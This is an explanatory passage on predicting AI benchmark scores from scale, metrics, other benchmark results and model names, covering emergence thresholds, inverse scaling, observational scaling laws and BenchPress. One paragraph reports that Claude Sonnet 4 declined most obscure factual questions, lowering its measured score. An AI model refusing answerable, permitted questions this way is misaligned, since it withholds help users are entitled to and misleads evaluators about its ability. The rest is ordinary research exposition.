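The threshold of 2.2 applies only to this training text and tokenizer, so forecasters can't use it to predict another family's scores. But small models in other families can also score too close to chance to help predict how larger ones will do. Du and colleagues trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, and these scored close to chance on the same four tasks. Forecasters would have learned almost nothing from them about later MMLU scores.

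It is less clear what the models learned at the threshold. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues raised some models above guessing level on MMLU by training them on other multiple-choice questions, which suggests that the format is part of the obstacle. But Du and colleagues found that scores on RACE, a reading exam with a format similar to MMLU's, rose from the start. They attribute the difference to MMLU's harder questions.

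Thresholds can also come from a model's structure. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer can't solve at a given difficulty unless it has enough layers, and presents this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. The average score on a benchmark that mixes many difficulties could still rise smoothly, because each difficulty would have its own threshold.

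Chance in training can also affect a model's score. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models repeatedly from different random starts. On some tasks the runs split into a successful group and an unsuccessful one, and the share of successful runs changed gradually with scale. A series of models could show a smooth trend or a jump depending on the random start, even when the metric was a continuous loss.

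Suppose one training run in five learns a task and scores 90%, while the other four score 10%. The average is 26%, but no model scores close to that. The best forecast would be a one-in-five chance of success, and a curve fitted to one model of each size can't give that probability.

The two sides disagree less than the word "mirage" suggests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo say they don't rule out emergent abilities, and Wei and colleagues accept that all-or-nothing metrics can hide progress. The cause of a jump makes little difference to someone predicting from published accuracies alone, because the small models' scores are flat either way. A record of the jump in another model family does help, which is probably why emergent tasks in BIG-bench were almost as predictable as the rest.

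### From the right answer's probability to accuracy

Multiple-choice answers are often only a few tokens long, so the ten-token calculation can't explain why their scores are hard to predict. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the problem through the steps that turn a model's output into an accuracy score:

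1. The model gives the right answer a log-probability, log p(right), measured against all the text it could have written.
2. Exponentiating this gives the probability itself, p(right).
3. Dividing by the total for the listed options gives the right answer's share, p(right) / [p(right) + p(wrong₁) + p(wrong₂) + …].
4. The model scores 1 if the right answer has the largest share, and 0 otherwise.

The wrong options enter the calculation at step 3. In this made-up example, a larger model gives the right answer three times as much probability as a smaller one and still loses the point:

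| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right answer | 1.0% | 3.0% |
| Probability of the strongest wrong option | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Right answer's share among the options | 42% | 40% |
| Score | 1 | 0 |

If the other two options are equally likely, the Brier score also gets worse, from 0.48 to 0.60. Only the log-probability of the right answer improves.

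To see how often this matters, the researchers tested five model families (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including ARC, HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The models ranged from 70 million to 13 billion parameters. For each question, the researchers calculated how strongly the result correlated with training compute across a family's models and checkpoints.

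On ARC-Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when scored by the log-probability of the right answer. Converting the log-probability to a probability doesn't change a rank correlation, because the models stay in the same order. Dividing that probability by the total probability of the listed options reduced the share of questions above 0.75 to 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed little, and switching to accuracy weakened the correlations further. The same order of metrics, from most to least predictable, held in 82 to 90% of the comparisons across benchmarks and model families, depending on the type of correlation.

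Larger models tend to give more probability to both the right answer and the wrong options. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability of the wrong options can vary by several orders of magnitude. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of each wrong option separately on each question, but leave open whether anyone could do this accurately enough. There is some reason to doubt it, because when Bhagia and colleagues tried to account for wrong options, tiny errors in their measure became large errors in accuracy.

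These correlations describe single questions, and they make benchmark scores look less predictable than they are. A score of 0 or 1 on one question can't track compute as closely as a continuous quantity does, but an average over thousands of questions can still rise smoothly. The researchers argue that the effect of wrong options doesn't simply average out, because a shift in probability matters only if it affects an option that can compete with the right one. This is a good reason to expect some error, but Epoch AI's back-tests suggest that the error is usually tolerable for a whole benchmark.

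### Tasks without a stable trend

A forecaster also needs the task to have a trend. Lourie and colleagues found that only 39% of Gadre and colleagues' 46 tasks have a smooth trend, but they used a strict definition that requires scores to fall on a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They count tasks that follow a sigmoid as irregular and put them in a group they call "breakthrough" scaling. A predictor based on sigmoids might therefore handle some of the remaining 61%, if it has scores from models past the start of the rise.

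Lourie and colleagues tested whether irregular scaling is a property of certain tasks, in which case forecasters could avoid them. They compared Gadre and colleagues' results with those from DataDecide on ten tasks that appear in both. To put both sets of models on one scale, they measured the loss of 200 DataDecide checkpoints on the same web text, C4.

The two sets of results showed clearly different trends on three of the ten tasks. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in DataDecide's. BoolQ scores showed a trend only in Gadre and colleagues' results, apparently because the losses of DataDecide's models covered too narrow a range. MMLU scores improved in both sets, but the curves differed in shape and noise.

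The choice of text for measuring loss reversed a comparison on CoQA, and it also made two groups of models look different on HellaSwag. Models trained on C4 and models trained on RedPajama, another large collection of web text, followed the same curve of score against loss when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured it on program code, the C4 models seemed to score much higher than RedPajama models with the same loss.

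A fit that works in one study is therefore weak evidence that it will work in another, even for a benchmark with the same name. Lourie and colleagues advise anyone using a scaling law to plot the scores and check the fit in their own setting. *Small-Scale Experiments*, a later paper that shares two authors with that study, reports that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity in scaling but do not eliminate it.

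### When larger models do worse

On a few tasks, scores fall as models grow. McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find such tasks and awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 entries (*Inverse Scaling*, 2023). Humans find many of these tasks easy.

In Resisting Correction, one of the winning tasks in the Inverse Scaling Prize, a model must repeat a sentence exactly, including any mistakes. In one example, the sentence contains "prios" where the writer evidently meant "priors". Small models usually copy the misspelling, while larger ones more often correct it, and GPT-4 got this example wrong. The researchers think larger models have learned more strongly what normal text looks like, and that this overrides the instruction.

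A forecast that larger models would keep getting worse would also have failed on most of the tasks. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested PaLM, which was trained with about five times as much compute as any model in the contest, on the same 11 tasks. Performance on six tasks, including Resisting Correction, fell with model size and then rose at 540 billion parameters. Four tasks still showed inverse scaling, and PaLM improved with size on the remaining one.

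The researchers' tentative explanation is that each task contains an easier, misleading task. In Resisting Correction, the misleading task would be to write correct English. A small model can do neither task and guesses, a medium-sized one does the misleading task, and a large one can ignore it and follow the instruction. They did not test this explanation directly.

The recovery was often incomplete. The largest PaLM still did no better than the smallest, or did worse, on Resisting Correction and on Modus Tollens, a logic task in which the model is told that P implies Q and that Q is false, and must conclude that P is false.

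Changing the prompt affected scores more than changing the model's size. When the researchers added an example with its reasoning written out and let PaLM reason before answering, it scored almost 100% on Modus Tollens at every size. A single example without the reasoning ended inverse scaling on the four tasks that still showed it, although scores then stayed flat or followed a U shape as size increased. A predictor given the task's name but not the prompt could therefore get even the direction of the trend wrong.

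An ordinary sigmoid function of model size either rises or falls throughout, so it can't describe a score that falls and then recovers. If scores fall with size among small models, the safest forecast for a much larger model is a wide range rather than a continued decline.

### Fact recall and reasoning

The kind of ability that a task measures also affects how well size predicts the score. Li compared four well-known benchmarks with the test of obscure facts, on which size alone explained 91% of the variation in scores. The comparison used scores published by the developers of open-weight models:

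| Benchmark | Models | R² from size alone | R² for Li's test on the same models | Monthly gain at a fixed size, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 1.99 |

The more a benchmark depends on reasoning, the less of the variation in scores size explains, and the faster scores rise among models of the same size. With GPQA Diamond scores rising 2 points a month at a given size, a size curve that was accurate a year ago would underestimate a new model's score by 24 points. On SimpleQA, the corresponding error would be less than half a point.

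Li's explanation is that better training can make reasoning more efficient but can't remove the need to store facts. Other researchers estimate that a model can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Specifying a founding year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits, so storing it uses the capacity of roughly two to five parameters.

The contrast is probably real but somewhat exaggerated. Li ran the obscure-facts test the same way on every model, whereas developers choose their own prompts and settings for the scores they publish, which adds noise to the other four benchmarks. SimpleQA, the only other purely factual test, has scores for just ten models. But a narrow range of sizes can't explain the low R² on GPQA Diamond, because Li's test has an R² of 0.90 on the same 30 models.

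How well size predicts fact recall also depends on the questions. A tenfold increase in size adds about 7 points on Li's easiest level, 30 on the fourth and only 2 on the most obscure. A benchmark made up mostly of very easy or very obscure questions would seem to show that size hardly matters. The type of fact makes a difference too. For well-known institutions and places, models answered 73% of questions about names correctly but only 47% of those about founding years.

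As with the later Claude Opus models, refusals can make a score understate what a model can answer. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1% on Li's test, compared with 72.6% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But at the fifth level of difficulty, Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 85% of the questions, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15%. We can't tell from these scores how many of the declined questions Claude Sonnet 4 could have answered.

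### Prompts, answer formats and software

Two scores on the same benchmark may come from effectively different tests. Lourie and colleagues list the differences between the software used in the two studies they compared. LLM Foundry, which Gadre and colleagues used, varies the number of worked examples by task, while OLMES, which DataDecide used, always gives five selected examples. The two packages also word their prompts differently and sometimes differ in whether they list the answer options.

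LLM Foundry changes the number of answer options on CommonsenseQA and Social IQa, which changes the score from guessing. A model that can only guess gets 25% with four options and 20% with five. A model halfway between guessing and a perfect score gets 62.5% with four options and 60% with five. A predictor that uses the wrong number of options would count these differences as differences in ability.

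An early version of LLM Foundry scored Social IQa against incorrect reference answers, and Gadre and colleagues used that version in at least some of their experiments. Lourie and colleagues therefore left the task out of their analysis.

Lourie and colleagues don't measure how many points each difference is worth, but two other results give a rough idea. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report a difference of more than 5 points from a change of software, and newer models gained a 12-point lead when the ARC-Challenge prompt listed the options.

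If the predictor has no record of these conditions, their effects set a lower limit on its error. When they are random and unrelated to the predictor's own mistakes, the two kinds of error combine as

measured RMSE = √(predictor's RMSE² + test variation²)

If test conditions typically move scores by 5 points, even a perfect predictor would have a measured RMSE of 5. Halving a predictor's own error from 4 points to 2 would only reduce the measured error from 6.4 to 5.4, so the better method would look like a minor improvement. Within one leaderboard, where every model takes the test under the same conditions, the lowest achievable error is closer to the variation between repeated runs.

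It is often worth cleaning up the scores before trying a more complicated predictor. A useful record of each score includes the prompt, the number of worked examples, the answer format, the software version and any reasoning setting. A forecast should specify the same details so that, if the score differs from it, readers can tell whether the prediction was wrong or the test was different.

### Metrics that are easier to predict

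Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by instead predicting the log-probability of the right answer, which follows compute most closely and changes even while accuracy is at chance. However, developers of closed models often don't provide the token probabilities needed to calculate it. It also ignores the wrong options, so converting it back into accuracy introduces the errors of developers' two-step methods.

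The Brier score removed the apparent jumps in LaMDA's results, but Du and colleagues' models still showed a threshold on MMLU when scored with it, and it did little to restore the link between score and compute on single questions. Like the log-probability, it requires token probabilities. It makes sense for a developer who has them to record both measures and rely on the log-probability for extrapolation.

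Partial credit works well for long answers, as the arithmetic experiment showed, and needs only the model's written output. But it may reward answers that are useless in practice, such as an invoice total with one wrong digit.

Sampling many answers per question makes it possible to keep the original metric. If a small model's true success rate is 0.1%, a test with 100 answers has a 90% chance of recording no successes. It takes about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success, and about 100,000 to estimate the rate to within about a tenth of its value. That could mean 500 attempts at each of 200 questions. This may be practical for a small model with short answers, but the compute required rises quickly when the model writes long reasoning or works as an agent.

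Extra attempts help much less on multiple-choice tests, because asking the same question again mostly reveals the model's probabilities for the options, which a developer can read directly. Distinguishing a true score of 25.5% from pure guessing takes about 30,000 different questions, roughly twice as many as MMLU has.

Users still want to know how often the model will give a completely right answer, so the forecaster has to convert the prediction back to the original metric. In the ten-token example, a predicted per-token accuracy of 95% gives an exact-match score of about 60%. If the true per-token accuracy is 96%, the score is about 66%, so an error of 1 point in per-token accuracy becomes an error of more than 6 points in exact match.

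## How much better is it to know a few of the model's other scores?

The company considering the 70B model may not want to run 40 benchmarks, but it could run three or four, and the developer has probably published some scores already. These scores reflect the model's data, design and post-training, which its size does not. In Pimpale and colleagues' tests on newly released models, predictions from a summary of each model's other scores had a third less error than predictions from training compute.

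This works because models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac in which a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. If most benchmarks largely measure the same few things, you can infer a lot about a model's other scores from a few of them.

### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag and HumanEval. They used principal component analysis, which replaces the eight scores with a few weighted sums called components. The first component captures as much of the variation between models as a single weighted sum can, and each later one captures as much of the remaining variation as possible.

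The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together for about 97%. The first is a weighted average of all the scores, the second emphasises mathematics and programming, and the third mostly reflects programming. The 97% comes from the same eight benchmarks that produced the components, so the components may not cover what another task requires.

To predict a new task, the researchers fit a sigmoid to the three components, S₁ to S₃:

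score = sigmoid(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α)

All families share these constants. Compute comes in separately, through a formula for each component:

Sₖ = θ_family,k · log C + ν_family,k

Within a family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with an R² above 0.9. The linear relationship is weaker for the second and third components. Each family has its own slope θ and intercept ν, whereas families in Sloth differ only in their intercepts.

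The components can distinguish between models that took about the same compute to train, such as Phi-2 and Pythia 12B. For multiplying two-digit numbers, one of the tasks Ruan and colleagues studied, the fitted formula uses the models' benchmark scores to predict 72% for Phi-2 and 20% for Pythia 12B. Most of the difference comes from HumanEval, where Phi-2 scores 49% and Pythia 12B scores 12%.

The researchers also convert such predictions into the compute a Llama 2 model would need to get the same result. For this task, Pythia 12B is equivalent to a Llama 2 model trained with about 2.4 × 10²² operations, which is close to Pythia's actual compute. Phi-2 is equivalent to one trained with 2.7 × 10²³ operations, about 12 times Phi-2's actual compute.

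### Emergent tasks and later models

The main test used four BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent: two-digit multiplication, three-digit subtraction, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the unscrambling and Persian tasks, Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the scores of the other 30. Many of those 47 models could already do the arithmetic almost perfectly, so the researchers cut the compute limit to a quarter for the arithmetic tasks. They also left GSM8K out of the inputs for those tasks because it tests similar skills.

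Predictions from the three components were much more accurate than predictions from compute, and predictions from parameter count were the least accurate. The researchers then varied the share of models they held out from 60% to 5%, choosing which to hold out either by compute or by score on the task. Over the whole range, the components gave a lower error than compute or parameter count in seven of eight comparisons.

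Predictions from the components have an advantage because they use the strong model's own scores on the standard benchmarks. "Predicting strong models from weak ones" here means fitting the formula only to weak models. Nobody could have made these predictions before the strong model existed, except by first extrapolating its components from smaller models in its family.

In May 2024, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas as predictions for future models, before the results existed, as OpenAI had done with its forecasts for GPT-4. By September they had tested the formulas on 20 newer models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen2 72B. The formulas extrapolated well on the four emergent tasks. They were somewhat off on GSM8K without written reasoning, but still more accurate than predictions from compute.

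The method can also predict how much a prompting technique will help. The researchers fitted one curve to GSM8K scores without written reasoning and another to scores with it, again using only models with at most the compute of Llama 2 7B. For a model equivalent to Llama 2 7B, the curves give 6% without written reasoning and 17% with it. For one equivalent to Llama 2 70B, they give 17% and 61%. Written reasoning therefore adds about 10 points for the smaller model and 44 for the larger.

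For closed models, whose compute is unknown, benchmark scores may be the only usable input. Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to weaker models' results on AgentBench, a collection of tasks for AI agents, and accurately predicted the results of GPT-4 and Claude 2. HumanEval had the largest weight, so programming ability was the best predictor of agent performance. When they held out a fifth of the models instead of the top tenth, the predictions were somewhat too low.

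Predictions are worse when the standard benchmarks don't cover the ability in question. For example, on a BIG-bench task that asks for a transcription in the phonetic alphabet, the forecast got the general rise in scores right but not its shape. On the BBH reasoning tasks, by contrast, compute alone gave reasonable predictions, possibly because the score is an average over many tasks.

Someone who has built a new benchmark doesn't need to test all 77 models to use this method. In a test on GSM8K, 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same curves as the full set of 47, while 20 models picked at random did much worse.

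### BenchPress and the sparse public record

Observational scaling laws rely on every model having a score on every standard benchmark, but published results for recent models have many more gaps. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks in which 2,604 scores fill only 23.3% of the cells. Their predictor, BenchPress, estimates the missing scores from whichever ones a model has.

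It first converts each percentage score s to a logit:

logit = ln[s / (100 − s)]

The logit is the inverse of the sigmoid, and it stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Going from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. BenchPress then puts all benchmarks on a common scale by subtracting each one's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Next, it applies the kind of matrix factorisation that Ye and colleagues tried on BIG-bench, learning two numbers, or factors, for each model and two for each benchmark. It holds the benchmarks' factors fixed while it solves for the models' factors, then does the reverse, and repeats this until the factors stop changing much. A small penalty on large factors keeps the method from fitting noise.

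Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose two factors because two recovered hidden scores best. They also found that two components explained more than 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no gaps. This second finding is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the block with ten benchmarks has only seven models, and so few models can't differ along many independent dimensions.

The first factor is general ability. The second separates long-document and programming tasks from web search and competition mathematics. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work by Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt that links the second factor to how much a model was trained for a kind of task, so this factor may partly measure preparation for the test.

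When the researchers hid half of each model's scores, BenchPress predicted them with a median absolute error of 4.6 points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. GPT-5.5 had a lower error on the same hidden scores when the prompt named the model and the benchmark. A version of observational scaling laws that used the eight most complete benchmarks had an error of 5.9 points, though this test favors BenchPress, which can use all of a model's known scores.

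BenchPress ranked two models correctly on a benchmark 84% of the time, and 92% of the time when their true scores were at least 5 points apart. On an updated table from August 2026, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, its median error was 4.4 points.

The gain over a simple guess varies with the source of the scores. On results from HELM, a public leaderboard, BenchPress had a median error of 2.9 points, compared with 4.1 for guessing each benchmark's median. On Every Eval Ever, a community collection of test results, BenchPress's median error was also 2.9 points, but guessing the median gave 7.0.

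### Predicting a new release

Hiding scores at random makes the test easier, as it did on BIG-bench. For a more realistic test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos used 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1). For each one, they fitted BenchPress only to models released earlier, revealed a few randomly chosen scores and predicted the rest. The median error across the 27 models was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

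The last of these figures is too flattering, because the calculation counts the revealed scores as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. When ten are known, the median of the 21 errors is the 11th smallest, which is roughly the smallest miss among the 11 hidden scores. Models with more scores give a fairer picture:

| Model | Scores in the table | Error with one known | With five known | With ten known |
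|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

For the three models with more than 60 scores, knowing ten scores leaves a prediction error of 4 to 6 points. Most of the benefit comes from the first five, and the next five reduce the error by only about a point. A single random score helps little, because it leaves an error of 9 points, close to the error from guessing the average in the earlier test.

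A company should get better predictions by choosing which benchmarks to run than by picking them at random. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five that best recover the other scores and found GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, MMLU-Pro, the puzzle test ARC-AGI-1 and a rating based on Codeforces programming contests. The median error with these five was 3.93 points. It was 4.55 with a cheaper set of GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, two mathematics tests and a code-editing test. Both figures again count the known scores as perfect predictions, and the researchers used the same table to pick the sets and measure the error. They advise repeating the search whenever the table changes.

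These errors aren't comparable with Sloth's 3.5 to 4.2 points. Sloth's figures are mean errors for older open models, all run on the same tests under the same conditions. BenchPress's are medians, which aren't affected by how large the worst misses are, and its scores come from many sources with different settings.

### Which models are hard to predict

Prediction errors differ about 40-fold between the easiest and hardest models to predict in the table. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that predictions were more accurate for reasoning models, models with high scores, models with many known results, and models whose pattern of scores was very similar to another model's in the table. Benchmarks were easier to predict when many models had taken them, when their scores varied little, and when scores on another benchmark tracked theirs closely.

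Among the 25 models with a disclosed parameter count, the scores of larger models were not reliably easier or harder to predict. Removing all other models from the same provider did not clearly increase the prediction error either.

The finding about size concerns the accuracy of predictions made from other scores, and has no bearing on whether a larger model will score higher, since BenchPress never uses parameter counts. With only 25 models, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect. The result for providers was close to their threshold on one of their two error measures (p = 0.011, with p < 0.01 required), so it is weak evidence that a model's relatives don't matter. It does suggest that a model's own scores already contain much of what a family label contributes, at least once half of those scores are known.

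The subject of a benchmark didn't matter much. Hiding the scores on all other benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, left the error about the same. Correlations between individual benchmarks can mislead. GDPval, a set of professional work tasks, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of web search, but only five models have scores on both, and all five are among the strongest.

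### How far to trust a prediction

A median error of 4.6 points means half the predictions miss by more than that, and someone deciding whether to skip a test needs to know which ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore trained a second predictor to estimate the size of BenchPress's error for each missing score.

The risk estimate uses two kinds of evidence. The first is how much the answers vary when the researchers make the same prediction with 14 other versions and methods. The second is how well the table supports the prediction, based on factors such as the number of known scores for the model and the benchmark and how closely the most similar model matches. The median error was 1.8 points for the fifth of predictions with the lowest estimated risk and 3.1 points for the 60% with the lowest estimated risk.

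The researchers also turn the risk estimate into a trust probability, the chance that the true score lies within a chosen number of points of the prediction. They group past predictions with similar risk and count how many were that close.

For a 90% interval, they divide the error of each past prediction by its estimated risk and find the value that 90% of these ratios fall below. They then multiply a new prediction's estimated risk by that value to get the distance from the prediction to each end of the interval. If the value were 4 and the risk 3 points, the interval would extend 12 points in each direction.

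The resulting 90% intervals are about 27 points wide, so a prediction of 70% would have a range of about 57% to 84%, which could cover both an ordinary model and one of the best. The 80% intervals are about 20 points wide and the 95% intervals about 35. More data on a benchmark narrows them. In a separate test on 23 benchmarks, raising the number of models with a known score from 5 to 20 narrowed the 80% interval from 32 to 23 points.

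These intervals are based on past errors for models already in the table. They should hold for similar new models, but scores for a new kind of model could fall outside them more than one time in ten.

### Models unlike those in the table

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt make a related criticism in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025). As Zeng and Papailiopoulos summarise it, such predictions are reliable only when the new model performs similarly to the models used in the fit. This is a serious limitation, because people often most want a forecast for a model that outperforms all earlier ones.

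Zeng and Papailiopoulos largely accept the point. In their own test, errors rose when they removed every model whose scores correlated at 0.95 or higher with the target's. They say BenchPress can't reliably predict a model's scores if it has no close neighbour in the table, and they suggest using the risk estimate to recognise such cases and running the benchmark instead. They also think observational scaling laws are better for predicting a model's scores from weaker models alone.

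Another option is to run the new model on a small part of the target benchmark and use the results to correct the prediction. *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) does this with a table of models and individual questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and matrix completion predicts an average score of 70%. The company runs the model on 100 randomly chosen questions, and it scores 66% on them, compared with a predicted 72%. The prediction was 6 points too high on those questions, so the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 64%.

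The correction removes any systematic error on average, even if the new model is unlike all the others and the predictions are poor. In that case, the method is no better than using the 100 answers alone. When the predictions are good, the confidence interval can be up to 30% narrower, about the same gain as testing twice as many questions. But the company still has to run part of the benchmark.

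Better methods of filling in tables may also help. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) introduces MatrixFormer, a neural network trained on more than a million artificial tables with missing entries. It can complete a real table without further training, and it gives a probability distribution for each missing entry, which a user could use to calculate an interval.

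Saha and colleagues applied this method, which was trained on artificial tables, to four collections of test scores, including an earlier version of the BenchPress table. With 15 scores known, it explained more of the variation than kernel ridge regression, a standard statistical method, on BenchPress and one other collection, and less on the other two.

When a model has no known scores, BenchPress's formula cannot distinguish it from any other model, so the natural guess is each benchmark's average. Size, architecture and training data would be most useful here. Zeng and Papailiopoulos suggest using such facts to find similar models before the first test, but have not yet built this into BenchPress.

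## Can a language model guess the score from the model's name?

BenchPress does not use a model's name, but people who follow the field do. They would expect a leading developer's new "pro" model to score higher than last year's "mini" before seeing any results. A language model may have learned similar expectations from its training text, and asking it for a prediction takes only a prompt.

Shan and colleagues developed their test of Claude Opus 5.5 while preparing an entry for the Predictive AI Evaluation Competition. They asked Claude to estimate a system's accuracy on a benchmark from the system's name, developer, release date, reasoning effort and harness (the software that runs the model on the test), along with five to eight sample questions. The prompt also included eight examples from public benchmarks, each with a few questions, a system and its measured accuracy. In the main tests,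 none of these examples came from the benchmark in question.

### How accurate the estimates are

The seven benchmarks on which Claude's estimates explained 50 to 89% of the true differences had at least 25 systems each. The researchers calculated this share as

K = 1 − variance of the errors ÷ (r × variance of the true accuracies)

K is similar to R², but it ignores any error shared by all the estimates on a benchmark. The reliability, r, corrects for chance differences between systems that arise because a test has a limited number of questions. The researchers estimated it by comparing the systems' scores on two halves of the test.

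Suppose four systems have true accuracies of 40, 50, 60 and 70%, and Claude estimates 55, 60, 75 and 80%. The errors are 15, 10, 15 and 10 points, and average 12.5. Subtracting the average leaves errors of 2.5 points in either direction, which have a variance of 6.25. The variance of the true accuracies is 125, so K is 95% if r is 1. Ordinary R² would be −0.3, because every estimate is at least 10 points too high. A high K means Claude can rank systems and judge the distances between them, but its estimates may still be far from the actual scores.

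To measure the full error, Shan and colleagues calculated how many of a system's own answers someone would have to grade to estimate its accuracy equally well. If the system gets k of n random questions right, the estimate from grading is (k + 1)/(n + 2). This starts at 50% and moves towards the observed share. For a system with true accuracy a, the average squared error is

[n · a(1 − a) + (1 − 2a)²] / (n + 2)²

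If the true accuracy is 70%, an estimate based on graded answers has an RMSE of 20 points with no answers, 16.7 with four and 13.6 with eight. Claude's estimates had an RMSE of 17 points on 277 cases (each one system on one benchmark) from the competition's public benchmarks, and 13 points on 400 cases from 44 other benchmarks. The researchers calculate that the first set is about as accurate as estimates from four graded answers, and the second about as accurate as estimates from eight. The figure of four is rough, with a 90% interval from 0 to 10.

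An RMSE of 13 to 17 points is too large for most decisions about which model to use. By the same formula, grading 31 answers from a system with 70% accuracy gives an error of about 8 points, and grading 100 gives about 4.5. The company considering the 70B model could therefore get a more accurate estimate than Claude's by testing the model on a few dozen questions.

Claude still did better than simple averages of past results. On the 277 cases, neither the average accuracy on other benchmarks nor the system's own average on them predicted scores better than guessing 50%. The sample questions alone also helped little. In an earlier test on 71 cases, hiding the system's identity raised Claude's RMSE from 14 to 21 points, compared with 22 for guessing 50%.

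### What a name reveals without a language model

Shan and colleagues also fitted a regression to features of the name (the version, the parameter count and words such as "mini" or "pro"), together with the developer and the release date. They trained it on other systems' scores, which Claude's prompt mostly left out.

They measured how often each method picked the higher-scoring of two systems on the same benchmark, where guessing would be right half the time. Their results come from two sets of cases:

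| Cases | Method | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 666 cases | Regression on name features | 74.4% |
| 666 cases | Claude, given only the system's name | 81.7% |
| 666 cases | Claude, given the full description | 82.0% |
| 357 cases | Release date, newest first | 64% |
| 357 cases | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol or Gemini 4 Carbon | 77–80% |

Only figures from the same set of cases are comparable. Claude was 7 points better than the regression with only the name, and the three language models were 13 to 16 points better than release date. But the gap between 64% and 74.4% doesn't show how much size and version add to release date, because those figures come from different sets of cases. Benchmarks with many systems count for more, since they supply more pairs. When each benchmark in the smaller set counts equally, the language models order 71 to 75% of pairs correctly, compared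 with 63% for release date.

The regression achieved about three quarters of Claude's improvement over guessing, using the same kind of facts as size and family predictors. Someone who already has a table of scores could run it with little compute instead of asking a language model.

Claude's estimates could add accuracy because they reflect how good each system is in general, or which tasks it is good at. Some evidence supports the second explanation. Shan and colleagues predicted each system's accuracy from two general factors, calculated from its scores on other benchmarks. Adding Claude's estimate reduced the squared error by 42% on 383 cases. However, the two factors explained only 22% of the differences between systems, which left a lot of room for improvement. With factors from Epoch AI's fuller table of scores, adding Claude's estimate reduced the error by 32%.

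### Knowledge or memorised results

Claude may also have memorised some of the scores it was supposed to predict, because the systems and the seven benchmarks all came out before its training text ends in June 2026. Adding the benchmark's name to the prompt reduced the RMSE only from 14.1 to 13.6 points on the sample of 71 cases. This small improvement might suggest that Claude wasn't recalling published results, unless it could already identify the benchmark from the sample questions.

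Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested the effect of names more directly by hiding them. They asked GPT-5.5 to fill in missing scores in the BenchPress table. For each missing score, the prompt gave examples from the five models whose known scores correlated most closely with the target model's, including those five models' scores on the benchmark being predicted. One version of the prompt used the real names of models and benchmarks, and the other used anonymous labels.

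| Predictor | Names | Median absolute error, points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Real | 3.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | Hidden | 4.70 |
| BenchPress | Not used | 4.63 |

Without names, GPT-5.5 did about as well as BenchPress, so a language model seems to have no advantage when it has only numbers. Real names reduced its error by a quarter. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that names can let GPT-5.5 draw on a model's reputation, an understanding of what the benchmark tests, and possibly memorised leaderboard results. Their experiment can't separate these effects. GPT-5.5's errors were much smaller than Claude's partly because it had similar models' scores on the same benchmark, so it wasn't guessing from the name alone.

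Related work gives more reason to suspect memorisation. In *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026), language models predicted the performance of other algorithms. Their predictions disagreed 2.6 times as much on newly generated datasets as on well-known ones, as one would expect if the models had seen published results for the well-known datasets.

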